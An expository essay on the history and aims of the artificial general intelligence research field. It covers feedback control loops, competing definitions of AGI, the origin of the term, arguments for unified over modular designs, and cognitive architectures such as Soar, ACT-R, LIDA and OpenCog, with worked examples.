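# Artificial general intelligence as the search for a coherent general-purpose control system

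## What the AGI field set out to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single artificial system whose intelligence applies across many domains, including domains new to it. It is also the name of a research field that formed between 2001 and 2009 around a book, a workshop, a yearly conference and a journal. The few dozen people who started the field thought AI had lost sight of its original goal of building a thinking machine. By the end of the 1980s, AI consisted largely of separate specialities, each with tools for its own kind of problem. The AGI researchers wanted one system that could perceive, learn, decide and act, whatever the task.

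Such a system is a control system in the engineer's sense because it uses feedback to steer its own behaviour towards goals. (Whether people can keep AI under control is a separate matter.) The idea goes back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1948 he described control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal.

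### The control loop

Take a heater with a target of 20 degrees, in a room at 14. At each step the heater measures the temperature, works out the gap to the target, and gives off enough heat to close half of it. The first gap is 6 degrees, so the room warms by 3, to 17. The next steps bring it to 18.5 and then 19.25. As a rule:

next temperature = current temperature + ½ × (20 − current temperature)

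The gap halves every time, so after six steps it is under a tenth of a degree.

This repeating cycle, in which a system senses its situation, decides, acts, and senses the result, is a control loop. The controller is the part that turns the system's readings and its goal into an action. Here the controller is one line of arithmetic, but it can handle some surprises. If someone opens a window when the room has reached 19.25 degrees and the temperature drops by 2 degrees, the next reading is 17.25 and the next step brings the room to 18.625. The heater has no representation of windows and corrects for the drop only because it measures the temperature again.

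To make such a loop general-purpose, a designer would have to change nearly everything except the cycle itself. The heater has one goal, which someone else chose, and it can measure its success with a thermometer. A general system would have to take on new goals, drop old ones, and settle conflicts between them, such as between keeping the house warm and keeping the fuel bill low. Chin and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with how people keep or lose control in a world with AI, make the ability to set and reset goals their first condition for being in control. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, with the lower ones serving the higher.

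The heater also depends on its designer having guessed right about the room. In a small room, where the same burst of heat raises the temperature four times as much, the first step would carry it from 14 degrees to 26. In a draughty room that loses a degree at every step, the temperature would settle at 18, where half the remaining gap equals the degree lost to the draught. The heater lacks what cybernetics calls "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to counter the disturbances that its surroundings produce.

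An engineer can repair both faults by hand, by changing the one-half or adding a term for persistent error. A general-purpose system would have to find the repair itself from the recorded effects of its actions. In an unfamiliar situation, it might also need to learn what to measure and learn actions that nobody had given it, which would be harder than retuning one number.

Deciding also takes time. One subtraction and one halving take almost none, but a system with thousands of facts and possible actions cannot go through them all while the room gets colder. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, expect an AGI to work with incomplete and often contradictory information, and with limited time and resources. The developers of Soar, a long-running design for a complete agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals), had made a similar point in a passage that the AI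 researcher Pei Wang (2007) quotes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field. They wrote that using all available knowledge on every task would be ideal, but that this becomes unachievable as knowledge grows, tasks diversify and deadlines tighten. A general controller therefore has to ration its thinking and memory as well as direct its actions.

### Narrow AI and AGI

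Narrow AI is AI designed for one problem or domain, or for one mental function such as vision. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Voss and Jovanović distinguish narrow from general AI by whose intelligence solves the problem. In narrow AI, they argue, a programmer or data scientist supplies the ingenuity and the program carries out the result. The heater is an extreme case. On this view, breadth alone would not make a system general, since a program with a thousand hand-built skills would still rely on solutions devised by other people.

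AGI has never had one agreed definition. In the *Introduction* to their 2012 collection *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang and Goertzel describe research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not limited to any narrow set of problems and able to extend to fundamentally new areas. The field's founding book also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), along with the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. By 2014 Ben Goertzel, one of that book's editors, was defining AGI more loosely, as a synthetic intelligence with general scope that generalises well across goals and contexts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes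 this version in its collection of definitions. It no longer mentions self-control, so a program that only answered questions and never steered anything might satisfy it.

"General" has caused as much trouble as "intelligence". Critics have taken it to mean that the system can solve every problem, a goal which, according to the current version of Wang's introduction, no AGI project has ever proposed. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". Wang finds several more defensible readings in use:

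- A system that can solve whatever humans can solve. This is the intuitive reading, and Wang notes the complaint that it makes humans the measure of intelligence.
- A system that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve. This is exact, but its best-known model, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.
- A system that can *try* to solve any problem it can represent, with no promise of success. This is the reading behind NARS, Wang's own system, and Wang concedes that others find it vague.

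Goertzel has said that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and that some are more general than others. If so, no sharp line separates narrow AI from AGI, and anyone who claims to have built AGI needs to specify how much generality they mean.

### From thinking machines to separate problems

The AGI researchers saw themselves as returning to the original programme of AI, and the early record largely supports this view. The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal, dated 31 August 1955, for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks lists its authors as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Their topics included human language and networks of artificial neurons. They accepted that their computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but Brooks quotes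 them as saying that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

Researchers then tried to build more general systems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver compared a problem's current state with the desired one and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, much as the heater does with temperature. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build a new kind of computer for AI. Wang and Goertzel judge that both projects fell short of their original goals, and that such failures made mainstream researchers wary of ambitious projects. Wang dates the turn to domain-specific problems to the 1970s and 1980s, so much of the field was already moving away from general systems by the time of the Fifth Generation project.

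Many people thought the turn was an improvement. Wang and Goertzel quote the leading AI textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig welcome a field that builds on existing theories, rests its claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence, and tackles real applications instead of toy examples. Wang and Goertzel do not dispute the practical achievements, but they object that the accumulated results had brought no clear progress towards a general-purpose system. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, extend the complaint to cognitive science, which they think all but abandoned its core subject in the same way. All these critics were building rival systems and stood to benefit if mainstream AI looked stuck. Still, the textbook's praise does not answer their objection, because a field can become more rigorous and more useful without getting closer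 to a thinking machine.

### The book and the name

According to Wang, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling the founding book in 2001. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), by Goertzel, describes two drawbacks of "Strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term: it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about machines having minds. "Artificial general intelligence" had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", psychologists' measure of general intelligence.

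The participants disagree about who coined the term. In the 2011 post, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, and dates the suggestion to "2002 or so". In *Origin of the term AGI*, a clip from a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Goertzel is less sure. He says that either Legg or the entrepreneur Peter Voss came up with it in an email discussion, and that both may believe they invented it. Wang, in the same discussion, preferred "general artificial intelligence". Voss and Jovanović say that Goertzel, Legg and Voss coined the term together in 2002. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say that Legg coined it alone in 2001.

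These accounts are all recollections by interested parties, years afterwards. A chapter by Voss (2002), dated 22 August of that year, announces the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the phrase was in use by that summer, though not yet as the main title. Legg is probably the best candidate for having coined it, since he is the only person every account names as at least a possible source. Goertzel contributed mainly by spreading the term, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports that most histories credit him with popularising it.

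Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the phrase before any of them, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and use general knowledge, and could stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues quote this sentence without the words "industrial or military", which hides how much the paper's subject shaped the definition. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could replace people at work, from running a mine to planning a battle, and it did not require the machine to be conscious or resemble a brain. Large companies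 later defined the goal in similar terms. Goertzel's circle learned of the paper only after their own book was out.

The book came out in hardback on 30 November 2006. Goertzel gives 2005 in both the 2011 post and the 2020 interview, but this looks like a slip of memory. In the preface to Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel writes that the earlier volume appeared in 2006 and that its authors wrote most of it in 2002 and 2003. Wang also gives 2006. Some citations date the earlier volume to 2007, its copyright year.

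### The workshop, the conference and the journal

The first workshop took place near Washington DC on 20 and 21 May 2006, according to the catalogue entry for its proceedings, some months before the book went on sale. About 40 researchers came. In his preface, Goertzel gives Bruce Klein most of the credit for organising it. The participants did not agree on what AGI was or how to reach it, and this is plain in the proceedings. One chapter surveys some 70 definitions of intelligence, and in another the designers of four rival systems answer the same list of questions so that readers can compare the systems. Panels discussed how to ensure responsible AGI and how soon it might arrive. Goertzel wrote that the "AGI Winter" was thawing and expected the field to look dramatically more advanced within two or three years.

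Wang says the researchers set up their own institutions because mainstream AI did not widely share their outlook. The first AGI conference met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, with 49 accepted papers on the organisers' list, and the conference has met every year since. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009. The AGI Society, which runs both, registered as a nonprofit in 2011. The field was small, and Wang and Goertzel admitted in 2012 that it was held together more by a shared attitude than by a theory. Its researchers saw AI as one problem that they could attack directly, without waiting for the specialities to finish their work.

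### Two senses of "coherent"

Wang and Goertzel complained that AI had become so fragmented that it was not easy, "if possible at all", to assemble its parts into a coherent system. They meant architectural coherence, in which the parts of a system work together as one and share knowledge, goals and limited resources. An architecture is the fixed plan of those parts and of how they pass information and control to one another. Wang and Goertzel observe that an AGI project often starts from such a plan, whereas a conventional project starts from a particular problem. The builders of Cog, a humanoid robot, used "coherent" in the same sense when they wrote of bringing the subfields of AI together into "one unified, coherent, functional whole", in a description reproduced on Wang's 2007 page.

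Without a shared goal, two control loops that each work correctly can still work against each other. Suppose the heater shares a room with a separate cooler, which closes half the gap to a target of 18 degrees at each step. The room settles at 19 degrees, where the heater adds half a degree at every step and the cooler removes it, so neither reaches its target.

Behavioural coherence is a different property. A system has it when its actions keep serving the same goal over a long run of steps. The founding book's "autonomous self-control" is close to this, but Chin and colleagues give the clearest account of how it fails, though they do not use the term. They describe goals that drift apart over time, short-term goals that work against long-term ones, and proxies that gradually replace the goals they stand for. A heater that adopted its latest reading as its new target would fail in this way.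 Even with a faultless thermometer and a well-designed controller, each draught would lower the target, and the room would gradually go cold.

A system can have architectural coherence without behavioural coherence, or the reverse. A large company may pursue one aim for decades although its departments keep separate records and fight over the budget, while a carefully unified design may wander off its task within an hour. Establishing architectural coherence requires finding out what passes between a system's parts, whereas behavioural coherence can be established by watching the system for long enough on tasks where it could go astray. Burnell and colleagues want to measure progress towards AGI by testing ten mental faculties separately and in combination. They deliberately consider only what a system can do, not how, so top marks on all ten would not show whether it was a single design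 or an assortment of parts.

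## Why the founders wanted one system and not a bundle of specialists

A system that passed all ten of those tests would be useful whether or not it was a single design. The founders of the AGI field wanted a single design because they doubted that a bundle of specialists could ever pass. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers think combining special-purpose systems will not produce a general-purpose one, however good each one is. The argument is older than the field, and its best-known version was about psychology.

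### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell, co-author of the General Problem Solver, was asked to comment on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he praised the papers but asked where psychology would be if their authors went on producing such work until they retired. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied, from the moon illusion to the way people recall lists. He also listed 24 either/or questions behind the experiments, such as whether the mind handles items one at a time or in parallel. Newell thought psychologists never really settled any of these questions, though they seemed to assume they could settle them one by one, as in the parlour game, and combine the answers into an account of the mind.

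In one of Newell's examples, people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three others in the right. They find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. In 1958 Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers later, in 1972, Wingfield and Byrnes proposed a new explanation based on how long each item has to stay in memory. Newell was confident that this would not end the argument either.

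He thought the theories were flawed because a person can do the same task by many methods, and they did not model how the person chooses and orders the steps. He called this missing piece the control structure. A programming language has basic operations, such as addition, and rules that determine which operation comes next. Someone who knows only the operations cannot tell which programs are possible. Similarly, a theory of memory without a control structure lets the theorist make up a new sequence of steps for every experiment, so hardly any result counts against it.

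Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models, including the control structure, that can perform the task. They could study one large task, such as chess, in full. Or they could write a single program that reads the instructions for many small tasks and carries them out. Such a program might take a standard intelligence test. This last proposal is close to what the AGI founders wanted, and Wang cites Newell's paper as the case for designing a whole system before its parts.

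In the paper, though, Newell exempted AI from his criticism of psychology. He wrote that in AI "we have the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. His argument therefore supports the founders only if AI later came to resemble the psychology he criticised.

### The same complaint inside AI

Ronald Brachman, president of AI's main professional society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), argued in a 2005 address that the field's split into specialities could defeat its whole purpose. In the published version, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006), he argued that components that are not intelligent in isolation can produce intelligent behaviour when they work together, and that a field made up of specialities leaves no place for studying how they do so. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*,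 a two-page piece in the association's magazine, called getting components to interact in larger systems the most important challenge facing AI. The association gave integrated systems their own track at its 2007 conference.

Mainstream researchers shared this complaint in a milder form, mostly asking the field to connect its components better. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, later reported some success with this at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Early attempts at integrated systems had failed, and several decades of separate research followed. In the 2000s the agency tried again, and its projects led to the first self-driving cars and to Apple's Siri. These examples show that engineers can combine specialized components into a working product without making it general, since a self-driving car can only drive.

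The AGI researchers expected that connecting specialist programs would itself cause problems. According to Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, passing data between components is technically easy, but using it consistently and efficiently is hard because the components usually rest on different assumptions. Suppose a vision program reports that an object is 70 per cent likely to be a cat, but a planning program accepts only statements that are true or false. The code to connect them is easy to write, but it must either discard the report or treat a guess as a fact, and the mistake affects every later step of the plan.

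Thórisson (2007), in *Integrated A.I. systems*, makes a more general argument about the couplings between components. A coupling is tight if a change in one component is closely reflected in the other, and rich if a lot of information passes across it. Where couplings are both tight and rich, understanding one part requires knowing something about the state of the others. Thórisson concludes that a model of one small component of a mind, built in isolation, will be incorrect as well as incomplete. This seems too sweeping, because Thórisson also says that the couplings in a human mind are a mixture of loose and tight, simple and rich. Researchers ought to be able to study at least the loosely coupled parts on their own.

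In 2007 Thórisson still recommended assembling modules by hand, with better tools and more sharing of code. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, he later gave up on this approach to AGI. Small successes in robotics had made people optimistic that it would work, but he now called that unlikely.

### Functions that no module can hold

In *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), Thórisson and Nivel argued for one system because some functions are transversal, which means they affect the whole system and no designer can confine them to one module. The three they name are attention, learning and a sense of time.

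The founders imagine a household robot that washes dishes, does the laundry, cleans, cooks and plays with the cat. Separate teams have built an excellent module for each task. While the robot is loading the washing machine, the cat jumps in. The laundry module has no information about cats. The cat module does, but it is designed for playing with them and is currently switched off. Something has to detect the cat, give it priority over the laundry, interrupt the loading, use another module's skill for picking up a cat, and then resume loading.

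Thórisson and Nivel call the missing piece "superglue software". It must bind a robot's separate skills together, move smoothly between tasks, and learn new combinations of actions and perceptions taken from different skills. It must also spot unfamiliar things and quickly guess what they imply, direct attention outwards and to the robot's own state, and keep track of time while doing all this. They expect a robot without this software to be extremely dangerous in an ordinary home.

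Why not write the superglue last, as one more module? Their answer differs a little for each function.

A general controller has to ration its thinking within every operation, for instance by limiting how long the robot examines the drum or how many steps ahead it plans. An attention module added at the end to do this could turn the laundry module on and off, but it could not ration the work inside that module unless the laundry team had provided a way to do so.

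Some lessons are hard to learn because they don't belong to a single skill. After the accident, the robot should check the drum for cats before it shuts the door, but this lesson isn't specific to doing laundry or to dealing with cats. To learn it, the robot needs a mechanism that can find patterns of interaction between components anywhere in the architecture.

Time is the least obvious of the three. Ordinary real-time software meets deadlines set by its designer but has no information about their purpose. Thórisson and Nivel contrast this with an agent that must reach the bank before closing time because it needs money to pay the baby-sitter. An agent that represents this purpose can work out what would happen if it missed the deadline and whether it could get the money another way. The deadline also limits how long the agent can think about the route, so it affects mental actions as well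 as physical ones.

They conclude that designers must plan for all three functions from the start. They also want to replace fixed components with processes that the system creates and drops as needed, an idea behind AERA, which they later built.

The paper reports no experiment. Its advice to plan early for attention, learning and time seems sound, for the reasons the robot illustrates, but its case for abandoning fixed modules is weaker, because separate specialists can run on top of a system-wide service. A computer's operating system, for example, divides processor time and memory among independently written programs and can suspend any of them at any moment. It would not save the cat, though, because suspending the laundry program does not stop the drum, and the operating system has no way to rank the cat's safety above the laundry. To do that, the shared layer would need access to the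 specialists' information, and it is an open question whether fixed modules can provide it.

### Counting the links

Thórisson and Nivel also predict that teams who assemble modules by hand will soon find the complexity of integration overpowering. A simple count seems to support them. If every module needs a link to every other, then *n* modules need

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

links. Eight modules have 28 possible links and twenty have 190, so two and a half times as many modules bring almost seven times as many links.

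This count of pairwise links proves little, because engineers rarely wire every module to every other. If all the modules read from and write to one shared memory, twenty modules need only twenty connections. A standard message format helps similarly. Thórisson had used both in 2007, in software whose modules posted messages to shared "whiteboards" and subscribed to the kinds of message they needed. Ten master's students used this software to build a simulation of a market economy in four weeks, with more than 40 modules of six types. Linking every pair among 40 modules would take 780 links.

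Modules can share a memory and still interpret its messages differently. If the vision module posts "cat, 70 per cent", each module that reads the message has to interpret the number correctly. Thórisson considered agreement on meaning much harder to achieve than delivery. The difficulty of integration therefore depends mainly on how much information each module needs about the others. The market simulation was probably an easy case, since companies and employees can interact through a few simple messages.

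### The case for one problem at a time

One good reason mainstream researchers worked on separate problems was that they could check their results. Wang and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which the vision scientist David Marr popularised. The researcher specifies the problem as a function from inputs to desired outputs, finds an algorithm that computes it, then runs the algorithm on a computer. Other people can prove theorems about the algorithm, time it, or compare it with a rival on the same data. Russell and Norvig welcomed this rigour in their textbook, but nobody could apply it to an instruction like "build a mind".

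Intelligence was also easier to study in parts. *Integrated architectures for Artificial Intelligence* calls for integration, yet it describes isolating the components of intelligence as vital for studying each of them. Thórisson grants that dividing nature into separate topics gave us physics and chemistry. Specialised programs also work, and a company can sell a good speech recogniser before anyone has explained intelligence. Wang concedes that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always specific to that problem.

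Wang replies that isolating a function often changes it. In research on analogy, for example, a programmer who describes two situations neatly in advance has already done the harder work of deciding which features matter, and the program only has to match the descriptions. Researchers also can't easily extract general principles from special solutions, because each solution mixes the principles with tricks that work only in its own domain. Wang compares intelligence to a tree because we can grow a whole tree but cannot produce a leaf alone. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about machine learning, where researchers study lifelong learning, learning from one example and the transfer of knowledge between tasks as separate topics. They think treating these as aspects of one system would make AGI easier to build.

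Wang also distrusts fixed sets of test problems as a measure, because someone can design a system that does well on them and can do nothing else. Wang would instead measure how widely and how quickly a system's abilities grow with experience.

The point about tests is good and applies to any fixed benchmark. The tree analogy is less convincing. If intelligence is one mechanism whose "functions" are just different views of it, then building one function alone is a mistake. But that premise is what's in dispute, and many complicated things, such as cars, are assembled from parts made by separate firms. Mainstream researchers also had the clear advantage of being able to show from year to year that their programs were getting better at something, whereas the AGI researchers had no agreed way to measure their own progress.

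### What air traffic control would require

Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, tried to make the goal more definite by starting from a real job. Air traffic controllers keep arriving aircraft flowing and a minimum distance apart. The rules can change from day to day, and so can the tasks that the staff want to automate. Nobody would let a new system take over all at once, so it would have to work beside a human operator and learn one task after another. Since people can do this job, the authors reason, an AGI able to learn whatever people can learn would have to meet the same requirements. They list nineteen, in four groups:

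| Group | What the system must do | Why the job calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of learning | Learn from worked examples, from data without feedback, from rewards and from teaching | Operators pass on knowledge by demonstrating and explaining |
| Cumulative learning | Learn many tasks, continuously and from few examples, building on old knowledge without losing it | The system takes on its tasks gradually |
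| Flexibility | Cope with surprises and new rules, recognise its own limits, manage time, accept inputs of varying size, gain new tasks through training alone, and let users switch off single tasks | Directives change, and so does the number of aircraft in range |
| Understandability | Express what it has learned readably, leave a trace of its decisions, and allow people to verify its functions | Hundreds of lives may depend on a decision |

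A change in the minimum distance between aircraft shows what they mean by flexibility. Ideally, the system would adapt almost instantly once an operator told it the new figure. A less flexible system would need retraining on that one task, and a poor one would need retraining from scratch.

The list includes modularity, which complicates the dispute over modules. Bieger and Thórisson want users to be able to switch off individual tasks that the system has learned. A system could allow this even if a single mechanism had learned all the tasks, so a unified design is compatible with separable skills.

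However, not everything on the list is a condition of general intelligence. The demand for readable rules comes from the wish to trust a machine in a dangerous job, and an AGI could presumably be general without them. Human air traffic controllers can't state what they have learned as readable rules either. Their employers trust them because of certification, regular evaluation, limits on working hours and colleagues who watch them work.

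Bieger and Thórisson then scored eight approaches by inspecting their designs, without running them. NARS and AERA met almost every requirement, while deep neural networks failed nearly all of them. Thórisson helped to build AERA, and neither AERA nor NARS had controlled any air traffic, so the scores are better read as claims about what the designs should allow. The verdict on neural networks is also dated. Bieger and Thórisson thought these networks could not learn from a single example, but large language models can now often pick up a new task from one or two examples in their instructions.

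### Three routes to one system

People who agree that the parts must work together can still disagree about what to build first. Wang distinguishes three routes.

The hybrid route is to develop each function first, by whatever method suits it, and then connect them. For the household robot, this would mean taking the best available vision, planning and speech programs and making them work together. Wang cites Brachman's address as the argument for this route. The difficulty is that the programs may not be compatible, as with the planner that cannot use "70 per cent".

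In the integrated approach, for which Wang cites Newell, the designer starts with an architecture and then builds modules to fit it, possibly using a different technique in each. The robot's designers could settle in advance how an urgent event interrupts a chore and where all the modules store what they learn. But they would have to decide where one function ends and the next begins, specify each function, and coordinate the results before seeing any of it work.

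Wang takes the unified route, which starts with a core that uses a single technique and extends that core step by step. Compatibility is much less of a problem because everything in the core rests on the same assumptions. The risk is that no single technique will cover everything a general system has to do.

The boundaries between the routes are not sharp. Brachman's address also stressed the value of architecture, so it would fit the integrated route about as well. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a US research plan, endorses both combining capabilities that different teams developed independently and finding a small set of basic elements from which to build many capabilities. *Objective and Path*, an outline on the website of Wang's university, calls all three routes forms of "divide-and-conquer" and ties the choice between them to the researcher's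 goal.

A unified system can still use specialised programs. Wang compares its core to a pair of hands and the specialised programs to tools. For any job, someone can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but a bundle of tools cannot replace the hands. The core would choose a tool, start it, monitor it and check the result. When no tool fitted the job, the core would have to produce a good enough answer itself. Wang would add the tools only once the core was mostly finished, and the core would have to be able to work without them.

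## Cognitive architectures that plan the whole before the parts

One of the remedies Newell proposed in 1973 was to build complete models of the mind, including their control structure. In the early 1980s he began building one with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Their system, Soar, is a cognitive architecture, a design meant to supply all the main mental functions of one agent. It follows what Wang calls the integrated route, in which designers plan the whole system before its parts.

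Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) aimed for a structure that would let a system perform the full range of cognitive tasks, use whatever method suited each one, and learn about all of them. The structure stays the same for every task, so an agent that flies a simulated aircraft and one that plays solitaire run on the same Soar program, and their builders add only knowledge. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes the difficulty as finding enough structure to keep behaviour coherent while leaving the agent free to adapt to its task.

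### One decision in Soar

The water jug puzzle is a standard exercise for Soar. *NL2GenSym* (2025), which describes a way for language models to write Soar's rules, also uses it. An agent starts with an empty five-litre jug and an empty three-litre jug, and must end up with exactly one litre in the smaller one. It can fill a jug from a tap, empty it down a drain, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

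Soar begins each cycle with input. Perception puts the current situation into working memory, a temporary store that also holds the goal.

Next, rules propose actions, which Soar's developers call operators. All the rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. A rule that proposes filling any jug that isn't full fires twice, once for each jug. The rules for emptying and pouring do not fire because both jugs are still empty. Other rules can reject a proposal or rank it above another.

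A fixed procedure then uses these comparisons to choose one operator. If the agent had a rule that favoured the smaller jug, Soar would select "fill the three-litre jug". Another rule would turn this choice into a motor command, the output phase would send the command to the robot's arm, and the next cycle would start with three litres in the small jug.

A beginner has no such rule, so the two operators tie. Soar's developers call this an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent can look for a reason to prefer one operator. There it selects and applies operators as before, but on imagined jugs, using rules that predict what each action would do. If it searches for the shortest solution, it finds this one:

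| Move | Five-litre jug | Three-litre jug |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the small jug | 0 | 3 |
| Pour it into the large jug | 3 | 0 |
| Fill the small jug again | 3 | 3 |
| Pour until the large jug is full | 5 | 1 |

Starting with the large jug would take at least six moves. The substate therefore returns a preference for filling the small jug, which breaks the tie, and Soar deletes the rest of the substate.

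Soar also keeps the solution, through a process called chunking. It works backwards through the rules that produced the result and picks out the facts about the main situation that those rules relied on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Here, the new rule is roughly to prefer filling the three-litre jug when both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre in that jug. The imagined moves lead to further ties, and Soar can store rules for those too, so the next time the agent meets the puzzle, it can make all four moves without searching.

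Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, and when the agent has chosen an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. Soar uses this last kind of impasse to break up large tasks. A robot that has selected "fetch" may have no single rule for fetching, so it enters a substate and works through smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Soar therefore needs no separate module for planning or for dividing a task into subtasks.

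Perception continues while a substate is active. In one of Laird's examples, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The proposals for the missing blocks disappear, which ends the impasse. Thórisson and Nivel's household robot needed a similar response when the cat jumped into the washing machine. In Soar, a rule could propose removing the cat and rank this above loading the laundry. Soar rechecks its current choice after every round of rule firings, so the robot would stop loading. However, a programmer would have to write the cat rule, or the robot would have to learn it.

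### How ACT-R learns which rule to use

John R. Anderson's ACT-R is the other long-lived architecture in this tradition. Laird compares the two systems in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). Soar's developers mainly want capable agents, while ACT-R's mainly want to model human thinking, including its delays and mistakes. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each with room for one item, such as the current goal or a fact just recalled. One rule fires at a time and takes 50 milliseconds, so the system can use at most 20 rules a second. Because of these limits, researchers can compare a model's timings with people's on the same task.

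When several rules match, ACT-R chooses the one with the highest utility, a number that estimates how useful the rule is. Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, give the formula by which it learns this number:

new *U* = *U* + *a* × (*R* − *U*)

*U* is the rule's current utility, *R* is the reward it has just received, and *a* sets the speed of learning. If *U* is 5, *R* is 10 and *a* is 0.2, the new utility is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. If the rule receives the same reward twice more, its utility rises to 6.8 and then 7.44, moving closer to 10 each time. The calculation is the same as the heater's, but with one-fifth instead of one-half.

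ACT-R measures rewards in units of time, as the effort a person would spend to get them. Each rule receives the reward minus the time that has passed since ACT-R chose it. If success brings a reward of 14 seconds, a rule chosen four seconds earlier receives 10 and one chosen a second earlier receives 13. Rules that lead to success slowly therefore have lower utilities. Adding random noise to the choice makes ACT-R occasionally try a rule with low utility, which can rise if the rule succeeds.

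ACT-R can also merge two rules that fire in sequence into one. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so the system has to relearn it several times before using it, whereas Soar can use a chunked rule immediately. Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to learn procedures as people do had to change it so that it also needed repetition.

### Competition for attention in LIDA

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built LIDA around attention, one of Thórisson and Nivel's transversal functions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how many small specialised processes in LIDA form coalitions that compete for a workspace with limited room. LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition's content to the processes for memory, learning and action, changing which of them can act in the next cycle. The results of a broadcast also affect what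 enters the workspace later.

For the household robot, one coalition might carry "the drum is half full" and another "the cat is in the drum". If the second won, every process would receive its message, including those that control the arm. A shared message board would also deliver that message, but along with all the others. LIDA's limited space forces it to choose what matters most.

### Albus's nested control loops

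James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, came to the same problem by working on the control of robot arms and machine tools. A vehicle's steering needs correcting many times a second, but its route may not need to change for ten minutes. A single loop running at one speed would suit neither task, so Albus arranged control loops in a hierarchy.

Each loop receives a goal from the level above, divides it into shorter steps, and passes these down as goals for the next level. Every level has its own sensor processing, way of judging plans, and world model, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of possible actions. Lower levels send summaries of what the sensors detect to higher levels.

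Albus proposed that each level should plan about ten times further ahead than the one below. If the lowest level plans 50 milliseconds ahead, the third plans five seconds ahead, the fourth 50 seconds and the seventh about 14 hours. Suppose a driverless vehicle has to cross a field. The 50-second level plans a path around a clump of trees, the five-second level steers between two rocks, and the lowest level adjusts the motors. The lowest level can correct a slipping wheel without changing the route. If the gap between the rocks is too narrow, the failure passes upwards until some level finds another way.

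A hierarchy would also end the conflict between the heater and the cooler, because a loop above them both would set their targets together. More generally, it helps keep behaviour coherent by deriving each short-term goal from a longer-term one. Albus meant his hierarchy as a theory of intelligence in general, and the later version, 4D/RCS, served as a design for the US Army's experimental driverless vehicles. But the designer has to decide in advance how many levels there are and what each one controls. That is easier for a vehicle or a factory, whose jobs engineers can list, than for a system that will face new kinds of job.

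### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

Goertzel's project, OpenCog, started in 2008 from the premise that different kinds of knowledge need different methods. One of its processes reasons with uncertain statements, another evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the best, and a third allocates attention using a kind of internal currency. All of them read and change a shared network of knowledge called the Atomspace.

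Goertzel calls the way they should work together cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, the others help it. Suppose the robot has to work out where the cat is hiding. The reasoning process starts from facts about cats, doors and rooms, and soon has far too many possible inferences to follow. A second process searches records of past days and finds that the cat was usually near a warm machine, so the reasoner can limit itself to the kitchen and the laundry room. Another time, the pattern search might find thousands of coincidences, and the reasoner could discard those that make no causal sense. Soar handles an impasse with more of the same kind of processing, in a substate, whereas OpenCog's designers want a different algorithm to take over.

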